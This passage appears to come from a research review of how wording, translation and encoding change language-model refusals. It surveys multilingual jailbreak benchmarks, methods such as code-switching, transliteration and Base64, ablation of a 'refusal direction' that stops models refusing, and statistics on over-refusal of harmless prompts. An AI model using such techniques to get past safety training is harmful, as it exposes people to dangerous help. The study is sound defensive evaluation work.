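No one has explained the English reversal. The prompts may be more effective attacks in English because they were written in English, but that can't easily explain why Grok and GPT went in opposite directions, since every model received the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

### Failing to understand the prompt

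If a model fails to understand prompts in other languages, English could look less safe by comparison. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok, the only model family where they saw signs of the problem. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, flagged responses that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of the responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined, and 4% of those in Javanese alone. Excluding these responses raised Grok's unsafe rates in those languages by less than one percentage point, and its unsafe rate in English was still 6 to 10 points higher.

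The check counted any refusal as a sign of understanding. This is a weakness because some small models refuse encoded text that they can't read, and a model might treat an unfamiliar language the same way. But the researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from the configurations that did worst in English. They found that the models complied in detail in English but gave short refusals in the low-resource languages, which is hard to explain by incomprehension.

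The 2.2% figure does not apply to other models, such as those in the study by Anyanwu and colleagues that understood few of the Yoruba requests. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, labels responses as jailbroken, refused or deflected. The "deflected" label keeps confused answers from being counted as refusals.

### When the translation changes the request

Mistranslation can make a model look more or less safe than it is. If a translation softens a request, a judge that checks whether the response helps with the translated prompt could count a reasonable answer as compliance, while SORRY-Bench's method should count it as a refusal.

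In MultiJail, better translations had slightly smaller cross-lingual gaps, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variance in $\tau$. Quality could not explain much because it varied little. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, which leaves 89% in good order. The poor translations had a larger average gap (0.58) than the good ones (0.13), but there were too few of them to have much effect across the dataset.

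Severe errors matter much more for individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues found six among the 50 largest gaps, compared with the two expected by chance. A Bengali translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a question about warming one up, and a Chinese translation turned a request about drugging someone's drink into a question about secretly drinking it.

One of the paper's broader findings also depends heavily on the English idiom in the hot-wiring prompt. The researchers report that large gaps are more common for physical harms such as theft, property crime and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination, perhaps because physical concepts transfer less well between languages. Theft has the highest average of any category among the 100 largest gaps, at 4.0, but at least seven of its 18 combinations of prompt and language involve the hot-wiring prompt. Without those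 seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, just below the figure for discrimination. Weapons and property crime remain somewhat higher, at 2.7, although only three combinations involve property crime. Mistranslation can't fully explain the hot-wiring prompt's results, since the Thai version had a gap almost as large as the Bengali one but wasn't among the six severe errors.

Machine translation into less common languages can lose far more. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used language models to translate 296 HarmBench requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether each translation fully preserved the meaning and the harmful intent.

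| Language | Translations that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Haitian Creole | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 91.2% |
| Lao | 88.5% |
| Igbo | 74.0% |

Suppose a model complies with 5% of faithful requests in any language and with half of the requests that translation has softened. These rates are invented, but 26% of the Igbo translations did fail. If all of those failures softened the request and a test counted all compliance as harmful, the model's rate in Igbo would be about 17%, more than three times its English rate, even with no weakness in its safety training.

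Migone found that bypass risk was concentrated in certain language families, which ranked in much the same order for every model. Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Migone cautions that this shared order is confounded with translation degeneracy, in which translations break down, for example into garbled or repeated text. Models may seem least safe in certain families partly because translation software handles those families worst. The order did vary somewhat between models, and those differences remained after all of Migone's controls. They are also harder to attribute to translation, since all ten models received the same prompts.

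### Translated, localised and native prompts

Even a perfect translation may poorly reflect what people ask in that language. Native speakers reviewed 30 flawless MultiJail translations that had extreme gaps. In 12, they found a concept foreign to the culture or a change in how threatening the wording sounded. One was a Bengali question about escaping the FBI to a country without an extradition agreement.

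Localised prompts replace such details with local ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) produced them automatically in up to 60 languages in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They removed the words that make a request harmful, translated the remaining frame, and then filled the blanks in the new language. In Russian, the blank in a harmless frame such as "How do I descale a ___?" might become "kettle" or, in a localised prompt, "samovar". They also filled the same frames with innocent words to make matched harmless prompts. The table shows compliance with harmful prompts built from HarmBench.

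| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Olmo shows no failures in English but fails on about one translated prompt in seven, while Llama does worst in English. The original prompts did not go through the blank-filling step, so the new content, rather than the language, may explain part of the difference between the first two columns.

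Neuwinger and colleagues found that localised prompts succeeded less often on average than translated ones on seven of the eight models they tested, though some failures appeared only with localised prompts. The two averages may cover different requests, because the localised set is smaller and contains only cases where a judge model accepted the local detail. Researchers often assume the opposite, that localised prompts are more dangerous. Gaikwad, for example, treats his machine-translated results as a lower bound.

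In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili adapt literal translations to local usage, then measured how strongly each version activated an internal signal that accompanies harmful prompts in English. Localising weakened the signal for Hausa and Twi in the three small models they report in detail, strengthened it for Amharic in one of them, and hardly changed it for Swahili in another. They didn't measure the models' responses, but their results also count against the idea that localising has one predictable effect.

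Prompts that native speakers write from scratch are the most realistic of the three, but the hardest to compare. If a model complies with 20% of prompts written in Hausa and 10% of a different set written in English, the Hausa prompts may be harder. Because no prompt appears in both languages, $\beta$ can't be separated from $\gamma$ in the formula. One solution is to write the prompts in the other language first and translate them into English, as *Lumen-bench* does with scenarios written in Portuguese. Any translation errors are then in the English prompts, so a higher failure rate in Portuguese can't come from a bad Portuguese translation. According to Zhang and colleagues, no existing safety dataset is natively written, comparable across languages and unambiguous.

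### Choices that can reverse a conclusion

Safety results for Llama-3.3-70B depend heavily on study design. Neuwinger and colleagues found the model less safe in English than in translation. It scored 0.64 on both the English and the four-language versions of *AIR-BENCH Live*. Anyanwu and colleagues found twice as many harmful responses in Yoruba as in English. These results could all be correct, because the languages, prompts and judges differed.

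Changing only the source of the prompts can reverse the result. Translation lowered Gemma-4-31B's compliance on HarmBench but raised it from 0.8% to 3.2% on prompts from WildGuardMix. Gaikwad left out HarmBench's copyright requests because Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. Had he kept them, English would have lost its perfect score for a reason unrelated to safety training. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that answers such questions in English but refuses them in Thai will look safer in Thai even though it is only less useful there.

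The language of the response matters too, as Mondal and colleagues found when they required English answers to Punjabi prompts.

A test without harmless prompts can miss differences between models that look equally safe. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each complied with 0.4% of Neuwinger and colleagues' translated HarmBench prompts. But GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the matched harmless prompts and Qwen refused only 3.5%, so Qwen has the larger harm gap. Safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the true over-refusal rates are probably lower, though both models faced the same prompts.

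Finally, some statistical tests can detect a difference in only one direction. *Lumen-bench* uses a one-sided test of whether models do worse in another language than in English, and Gaikwad does the same with his pooled results. This is a fair way to check the usual hypothesis, but for Grok, which did worse in English, it would have shown no evidence of a gap.

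## Why does refusal depend on wording as well as meaning?

Refusal can fail because a prompt puts a model's training goals in conflict, or because safety training did not cover the prompt's wording. Experiments on small open models show that recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate steps, so a model may recognize that a translated request is harmful and still answer it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in low-resource languages, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on persuasion.

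### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call the first explanation competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two goals against the third. To test this, they told GPT-4 to follow style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and it complied with 8 of 32 harmful requests. When they reversed the rules, it complied with none. They argue that larger models will have the same problem, because the usual training method also penalises a model for moving too far from its original text predictions.

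Wei and colleagues' second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may be able to follow a request in Base64 without having learned to refuse one. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand Base64 requests and complied with 3%, while GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%. But the prompts in that test also asked for the answer in Base64. When the researchers encoded the request but asked for a plain answer, GPT-4 complied with 3 of 32 requests, compared with 1 when the requests were not encoded, and Claude complied with none in either case. Unfamiliar input alone therefore did not prevent most refusals.

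Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanations only indirectly because they had no access to the companies' training data. They did not test persuasion techniques, and they mention translation but report no results for it. The table extends their explanations to all four families of mutations.

| Family | Better explanation | Where the fit is poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Competing objectives | Praise and family ties add no instruction that a refusal would disobey |
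| Writing style | Mismatched generalisation, except for role play | Typos cause new refusals about as often as new compliance |
| Encoding | Mismatched generalisation | Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmless requests in look-alike letters |
| Translation | Mismatched generalisation | Grok was less safe in English than in any other language tested |

The first explanation would fit almost any result if it were stretched to cover praise, by arguing that people in human writing tend to help when they are praised and so predicting text competes with safety. Both explanations also address only why models comply too often, not why some mutations make a model refuse more.

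### The refusal direction

Mismatched generalisation could mean that a model misses the harm in a Zulu request, or that it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Researchers can't tell which from compliance rates, so they look inside open models.

The numbers that represent a token at each layer of a model are called activations, and they mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

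$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction in that space, pointing from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. They computed it at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the version that had the most control over refusal while changing other behaviour little. To remove the direction from a set of activations $x$, they used

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

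where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1 and $\hat{r} \cdot x$ is the prompt's score on the direction. In two dimensions, if $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ is (5, 5), the score is 7. Removal gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero.

In 13 open models from 2023 and 2024, removing the direction from the models' activations stopped most refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because the researchers changed the activations themselves, these results are causal evidence that the direction affects refusal.

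This direction doesn't fully account for refusal. With it removed, Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing because a request is too vague. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so a single direction remains a useful approximation.

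### Recognizing harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, identifies a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgment of the instruction. In a LessWrong post of the same title, the researchers add that a model may refuse a request it judges harmless, which could explain some over-refusal.

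The directions for harm and refusal are also distinct in other models. *HARC* (2026) reports that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that a similar structure appears in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found them at right angles in every layer of Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages, so a change along one leaves the score on the other unchanged. A mutation could therefore weaken refusal while the model still recognizes the harm.

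Wording and meaning also contribute separately to refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful and harmless prompts, with and without alarming words, using 120 prompts of each type. In a logistic regression, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and alarming wording by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). If those multipliers held for every prompt, removing the alarming words would lower a 99% refusal rate to 92% and a 90% rate to 50%, so rewording would have a larger effect where refusal was already less certain. This evidence is correlational because the prompts came from existing datasets that may differ in other ways.

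### Do models register harm in other languages?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and found that removing the English refusal direction also stopped refusal in the other languages. They argued that models still complied more in some languages because the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in those languages.

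Their figures fit this explanation badly. They measured separation with a silhouette score, where 1 means two distinct clusters and 0 means heavy overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, where the separation was worse.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that a signal of harmfulness is usually present in the model's activations but too weak to trigger refusal. Across 23 languages and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every prompt on it. The AUC, which is the chance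 that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was above 85% in most languages, including some where the models seldom refused. Guessing would give 50%. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range where the models refuse.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety*, Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English refusal signal remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

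$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 10% means that the step from harmless to harmful prompts in the other language goes a tenth as far along the English direction as the same step in English. The value was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. The researchers conclude that the models have no universal representation of harm, at least in these languages.

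A small retained signal can still distinguish harmful prompts well. Suppose harmful prompts in Twi score 1 unit higher than harmless ones on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and the gap in English is 12 units. Twi then retains only 8% of the English signal, but if the scores are normally distributed, the AUC in Twi is still 0.92. Many of the two studies' results could therefore be compatible.

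The negative values are harder to reconcile. Oppong and colleagues report −7% for Amharic in Llama, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average, but Aziz and colleagues' weakest results for low-resource languages were still far above chance. The studies used different prompts and layers, and one used a direction from English alone while the other pooled ten languages. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

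The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues also think that models encode harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal, and they cite a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. Aziz and colleagues claim only that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures. But their harmful prompts come from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions, so a direction computed from them may partly detect topic instead of harm, which weakens their evidence.

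### Minionese

The Minionese benchmark pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure, which makes it harder for a model to recognize harm. Ifebi and colleagues took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and had GPT-5.4 make harmless versions by replacing the harmful phrases, and people checked the results. They applied four mutations to both versions in 18 languages, which gave 55,440 prompts, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The table shows their four language resource tiers and the share of language-mutation combinations in which each model mostly refused.

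| Tier | Languages | Llama | Qwen | Aya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | 31% | 50% | 31% |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese | – | – | 5% or less |

Ifebi and colleagues describe a sharp change between tiers 2 and 3. Their percentages match counts of language-mutation combinations, not prompts. Four languages and four mutations give 16 combinations per tier, so Llama's fall from 75% to 31% is a fall from 12 combinations to 5. Counting this way can make a gradual decline look sudden, because a combination changes category only when it crosses a cutoff. The paper reports that few combinations fell in between, which supports a real threshold. But Aya's tier 4 figure is hard to reconcile with its average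 success rate of about 35% for plain translation in that tier.

The mutations gave different results:

- **Plain translation** succeeded about 8% of the time on Llama in tier 1 and over 70% in tiers 3 and 4. Hindi was an exception, at 15%.
- **Translationese**, which the researchers made by translating into a language, back to English and out again, raised Hindi's rate on Llama from 15% to 48%. The extra steps can also change what a prompt asks for.
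- **Code-switching** translated only the words that distinguished the harmful prompt from its harmless partner. It worked 82% of the time on Llama in Yoruba and 46% in Guaraní. A model that doesn't know those words sees an English sentence with its harmful part missing, so some of these successes may be failures to understand.
- **Transliteration** succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on Llama in Chinese, Korean and Hindi, but almost never in Scottish Gaelic on Qwen, where plain translation had succeeded 90% of the time. For Gaelic, this mutation meant conversion to Latin letters, which the language already uses. So large a drop suggests a fault in the prompts or the scoring.

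Ifebi and colleagues counted any response that was not a refusal as a success. Their filter for incoherent responses checked language and length but not whether the response addressed the request. By this measure, plain translation into Yoruba succeeded 100% of the time on Llama. In Anyanwu and colleagues' study, native speakers judged few of the same model's Yoruba responses harmful and thought it had understood hardly any of the requests.

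To explain the failures, Ifebi and colleagues assume that a model refuses when a prompt's score on the refusal direction exceeds a fixed value. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize harmful prompts from the model's activations. In tiers 1 to 3, the probes had an AUC of at least 85%, even in conditions where the models often complied. They infer that the refusal mechanism was intact but was not triggered, because the harm signal lay mostly in directions that contribute little to the refusal score.

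In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' performance fell almost to chance in the late layers, which suggests that the models did not represent the harm at all. Aziz and colleagues, however, detected harmful Yoruba prompts well above chance in two of the same models. The matched pairs may explain the difference, since they give a probe fewer differences in topic to detect, but Aziz and colleagues also measured earlier layers, which may explain it instead. If the matched pairs are the reason, "action failure" describes mid-resource languages such as Turkish better than Yoruba.

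All of this evidence is correlational, as Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test whether raising a Turkish prompt's refusal score would make the model refuse it.

### What adding the direction shows

Aziz and colleagues added their refusal direction to prompts in low-resource languages and recovered many refusals, but they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B for prompts in three languages that earlier studies had left out.

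| Language | Compliance before | After adding the English direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The English direction therefore works fully in Belarusian and about halfway in the other two languages. The reverse transfer mostly fails. Removing the direction computed from Bashkir prompts raised compliance in English only from 5% to 6%. This may be because the model rarely refuses in Bashkir, so the difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts contains little information about refusal. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, a position between Wang's and Oppong's. However, she tested only one model and checked the Bashkir translations without speaking the language.

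The intervention can make a model refuse in Tajik, but it also makes models refuse harmless questions about yoga, so these results don't show that the model had detected the harm.

Aziz and colleagues came closer to testing recognition by adding the direction only when a classifier labeled the activations as harmful. The models became better at refusing harmful prompts while answering harmless ones, so the activations contain usable information about harm. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had caught but the model answered even with the direction added. The step that fails therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

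### Gaps in safety data

If the mismatched generalisation explanation is right, models should be weakest in areas with the least safety data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 20 published datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found no material on self-harm or sexual content written originally in Hausa or Swahili. One collection for training guard models has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, but Hausa and Swahili are not included.

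Some of the existing data is weaker than it looks. A Swahili dataset of 101,014 labelled items is a merger of three older ones. Another project used the same process to translate safety policies into Swahili and Hausa. The Swahili translations scored 93 for quality, but the Hausa translations scored 66, below the project's threshold for acceptance. The Swahili score suggests that better data is achievable.

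The audit covers public datasets, many of them built to detect hate speech. Companies may have private data that fills some of the gaps. Onuoha and colleagues argue that having too little data leads to unsafe models, but they don't test this claim. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with Hausa safety data and one without, and compare their refusals.

### Missing evidence on persuasion

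The causal experiments with directions cover plain harmful requests and translations. The closest work on persuasion is *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), which identifies internal states where intervening changes both refusal and harmful compliance under role play. But expert endorsements and claims of urgency differ from fictional scenes and remain untested.

The matched prompts from the Wharton experiments would suit such a test. A researcher could give an open model a persuasive prompt and its matched control, then compare the scores on the harmfulness and refusal directions. If only the refusal score fell, the model would still represent the request as harmful but be less likely to refuse it, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. If the harmfulness score fell too, the persuasive cue would also have changed how harmful the request appears in the model's representation.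 Restoring each score separately would show which drop caused the extra compliance.

This affects how a safety test should count persuasion. A lower harmfulness score could reflect good judgment if the prompt gave a relevant reason, but it would be an error if the prompt only used flattery. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the commercial models behind the latest Wharton results, so the experiment would have to use an open model or be run by one of the companies.

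## Can a test with one wording per request measure safety?

Refusal depends partly on wording, so a benchmark that words each request in only one way can miss failures that another wording would reveal. Zhou and colleagues measured how much it misses by sending five models the same harmful requests in five wordings. Rewording lowered a model's overall failure rate more often than it raised it, but every model handled some requests safely in the base wording and failed on them in another. A test with one wording can therefore give a rough idea of how often a model fails, but not of how many requests it would refuse in every wording.

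### The same prompts for every model

The researchers took 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. Besides the base prompt, they prepared four mutations of each:

- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back into English
- a machine translation into Chinese
- a code-switched version, in which a program kept the English sentence but put noun phrases into Chinese
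- an indirect framing, which turns the request into a hypothetical or roundabout question, such as "What might someone do about limescale in a kettle?"

Every model received the same 1,850 prompts, all written in advance. Some earlier tests asked the tested model to translate or reword the prompts itself, so the results depended on its skill at that task as well as its safety. Safety-trained models also tend to refuse to reword harmful text, or to soften it, while translation software does neither for safety reasons. Only the indirect framing required a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the five models tested.

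Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses, so no tested model shared a maker with the judge. Like SORRY-Bench's judge, it compared each response with the base request. A human annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing Claude's labels, and the two agreed closely on which were harmful (kappa 0.86). Kappa was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for code-switched prompts, so errors in reading Chinese are unlikely to explain the differences between forms.

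### Two results that seem to conflict

The table gives the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe response. In the last column, a request counts as a failure if any of its five forms drew an unsafe response.

| Model | Base | Paraphrase | Chinese | Code-switched | Indirect | Average | Any of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 16.8 |
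| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 25.1 |

No mutation was the worst for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each mutation with the base prompt using McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose outcome changed. When they translated the requests into Chinese, 24 outcomes on GPT-4o mini changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe. If translation made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this lopsided would occur about once in 95,000 tries.

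There were 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Six comparisons remained significant. The mutation made GPT-4o mini less safe in Chinese and made the model safer in the other five comparisons. Smaller effects could still exist among the remaining 14, because the typical comparison was based on only 26 changed requests.

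The apparent protection in Chinese may also be weaker than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate was half as high in Chinese as in English, but it also refused less often (58.6% against 71.4%). At least a third of its Chinese responses must have neither refused nor given usable harmful content. Zhou and colleagues cut every response off after 256 tokens and warn that this could have removed harmful detail that comes late in an answer.

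The second result is that the models handled 5% to 13% of the 370 requests safely in the base wording but unsafely in at least one other wording. As a share of only the requests that each model handled safely in the base wording, the range is 6% to 15%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that testing several wordings can reveal more failures even when no mutation is more dangerous than the base prompt on average. The model gave unsafe responses to 55 base prompts, 53 paraphrases, 29 Chinese translations, 24 code-switched prompts and 27 indirect ones. These 188 unsafe responses were spread over 103 different requests, including 48 that it had handled safely in the base wording. Its failure rate was therefore 14.9% on the base prompts alone, but 27.8% when a request counted as a failure if any of its five wordings drew an unsafe response.

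The paper's title says that single prompts underestimate how sensitive safety is to surface form. This is true of the any-failure count but not of the average unsafe rate across the five forms. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the base prompt gave a higher unsafe rate than that average.

Tests of ordinary ability show a similar pattern. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and found that average accuracy barely changed between templates when a judge model graded the answers. They concluded that models are less sensitive to wording than previously thought. But when humans graded a sample of 300 questions, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict in all 12 templates.

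### Wording or chance?

Five attempts tend to find more failures than one, even if the wording stays the same. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues sent each base prompt five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic still change the text at that setting, and 98% of DeepSeek's repeats differed in wording. But none of the safety labels changed, so neither model had a new failure on any of the 370 requests. With mutations, GPT-4o mini had new failures on 9.2% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 on 6.2%.

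This is strong evidence for those two models. The researchers did not repeat the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap, and the result may not hold for that model. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts five times each on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts got more than one label, about the same share that Zhou and colleagues attribute to wording. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% did.

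The two studies differ in what they counted and in the requests they used. Larsen used three labels (refuse, partial and comply) and counted changes in any direction, including some that came from the judge. In Larsen's detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, and none of Zhou and colleagues' four categories covers copyright. Even so, nobody can assume that the noise is zero for a new model.

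Zhou and colleagues also argue against chance by calculating that, if each form failed independently at the observed rates, 26% to 58% of requests would fail in at least one form. They found only 12% to 28%. This shows that the same requests tend to fail in several forms. It doesn't rule out chance, because some requests are more likely to fail than others, and repeated runs of one prompt would overlap in the same way. The argument that wording matters therefore depends on the repeated runs.

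Most people also don't use chatbots at temperature 0. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each prompt 100 times and found an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. A prompt that fails 5.5% of the time will pass a single run 94.5% of the time. But a 5.5% average could also mean that a few prompts fail every time, so a study has to report how failures are distributed across prompts to show that a model is erratic.

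### Checking intent

Claude also rated whether each mutated prompt was still the same request as its base prompt. The share rated as the same was 91.9% for paraphrases, 93.8% for Chinese translations, 94.1% for code-switched prompts and 82.4% for indirect prompts. Indirect framing sometimes turned a request for instructions into an abstract question, which probably explains part of the low unsafe rates for indirect prompts.

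When the researchers dropped the prompts that failed this check, Gemini 2.5 Pro's any-failure rate fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, or by about 7 requests, and the rates for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same. Changed intent therefore accounts for little of the effect. However, Claude rated both intent and harm, so if it misunderstands a prompt, it may make the same mistake twice. A second judge or a bilingual reader would be a better check.

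### How many wordings are enough?

Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of the failing requests a test with fewer forms would have caught, averaging over every possible choice of forms. One form catches 53% of them, two catch 73%, three catch 85% and four catch 93%. The figure for one form ranges from 37% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The base prompt alone catches about 58%, slightly more than a form picked at random.

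The five forms catch 100% of failures because the total includes only failures found with those forms. The set contains no persuasion, slang or ciphers, and three of the four mutations rely on the same translation software. If a sixth form uncovered new failures, every one of these percentages would fall, so it would be a mistake to treat three wordings as enough in general. The researchers acknowledge this and say the curve describes only these five forms.

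### Harmless prompts change too

The researchers put 250 harmless prompts from XSTest through the same mutations. The share of prompts that a model answered in the base wording but refused in at least one other wording was 6% for both GPT models, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3. For the last two models, new refusals of harmless prompts were more than twice as common as new failures on harmful ones.

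So rewording seems to change decisions in both directions, not only to weaken safety. But the harmless prompts don't match the harmful ones in topic, so they can't yield a harm gap. XSTest's prompts are also designed to resemble harmful ones, so decisions on everyday questions would probably change less. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) offers a larger set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped into clusters of close paraphrases, so a tester can check whether a model accepts one wording and refuses another.

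### Average, worst form or any failure

Two invented models show how far the summaries can diverge. Each fails on 10 out of 100 requests in every one of five forms. Model A fails on the same 10 requests each time, so its any-failure count is 10%. Model B fails on a different 10 each time, so its count is 50%. Their averages are identical. In general, if $r_f$ is the failure rate for form $f$, the any-failure count $A$ lies between two limits:

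$$\max_f r_f \;\le\; A \;\le\; \sum_f r_f$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limits are 14.9% and 50.8%.

An average is the right summary for ordinary use if its weights match how people write. Giving Zhou and colleagues' five forms equal weight assumes that a fifth of users mix English and Chinese in one sentence, which is far from true for most products.

The worst single form matters when different groups of people use different forms. GPT-4o mini's average of 8.8% looks close to its base rate, but its rate for prompts in Chinese is 13.5%.

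The any-failure count fits the case of an attacker who can try every version of a request, but it is the easiest of the three to inflate because adding another wording can raise it but never lower it. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) shows the same effect in a test of general performance. Llama-2-70B's worst score per query fell from 29.2 with one paraphrase to 9.4 with eleven, and its best score rose to 54.9.

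Repeating a prompt with the same wording also raises the number of cases counted as failures. In *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, the share of cases with at least one failure rose from 46.0% with one run to 55.0% with four runs of the same prompt.

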